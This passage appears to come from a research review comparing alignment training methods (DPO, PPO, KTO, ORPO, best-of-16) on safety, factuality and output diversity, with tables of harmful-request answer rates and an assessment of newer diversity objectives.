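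In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured safety and diversity in the same models. They trained LLaMA-7B, after SFT, on ordinary and safety-related preferences with four methods: DPO; PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF; KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model. They also tested best-of-16 selection from the SFT model.

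A larger model judged factuality, safety, conciseness and proactivity, meaning whether a refusal offered a helpful alternative. It agreed with human raters 98.4% of the time on safety, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, on two test sets outside the training data.

| Method | BeaverTails, 0.1 | BeaverTails, 1 | DataAdvisor, 0.1 | DataAdvisor, 1 |
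|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 58.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 54.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 31.2% | 28.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 18.0% | 17.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 12.6% | 11.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

Three of the four training methods reduced diversity compared with SFT, as measured by embedding distance. The exception, ORPO, was also the least safe of the four. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between diversity and safety, because four methods are too few to establish one and their combined diversity scores were about equal. The comparison with SFT is even weaker evidence, because the SFT model had no safety training.

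The temperature results are better evidence that diversity can increase without lowering quality. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 made answers much more diverse, but the share of harmful requests answered fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, and factuality did not decline. Best-of-16 improved most, as expected when a reasonable scorer has more varied candidates to choose from. However, PPO's failure rate on DataAdvisor rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, and averages like these are weak evidence about very rare failures.

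No method was best on every measure. DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar data, DPO and PPO were the safest, and PPO best combined short answers with helpful refusals. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method to suit the application. Their main comparison used one size of an old model, and they tested none of the new objectives.

### Which claims of no trade-off hold

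| Method | Quality when diversity rose | Tuned temperature as a baseline | Safety tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference learning | Fell, but less than with temperature alone | Yes | No |
| QEMPO | Equal to RLHF or higher | No | No |
| IPS-GRPO | More valid answers found, reliability of one answer not reported | No | No |
| MODA | Usually fell in the varied answers | No | No |
| DivPO, as tested against MODA | Mixed | No | No |

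QEMPO's models were more varied than RLHF models and no worse on average, which supports its claim in a narrow sense. It is unknown whether RLHF at a slightly higher temperature would have matched them. In theory, IPS-GRPO avoids a trade-off between quality and diversity when every correct answer earns the same reward, and the puzzles come close to that case. Soft preference learning improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it, and min-p can remove some of its advantage.

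These results show that ordinary objectives reduce variety more than the task requires, but not whether the new objectives make harmful answers more common. To test this directly, researchers could compare how often models trained with α/β at 1 and at 2 answer the same harmful requests, using enough samples to detect a rate of one in 10,000.
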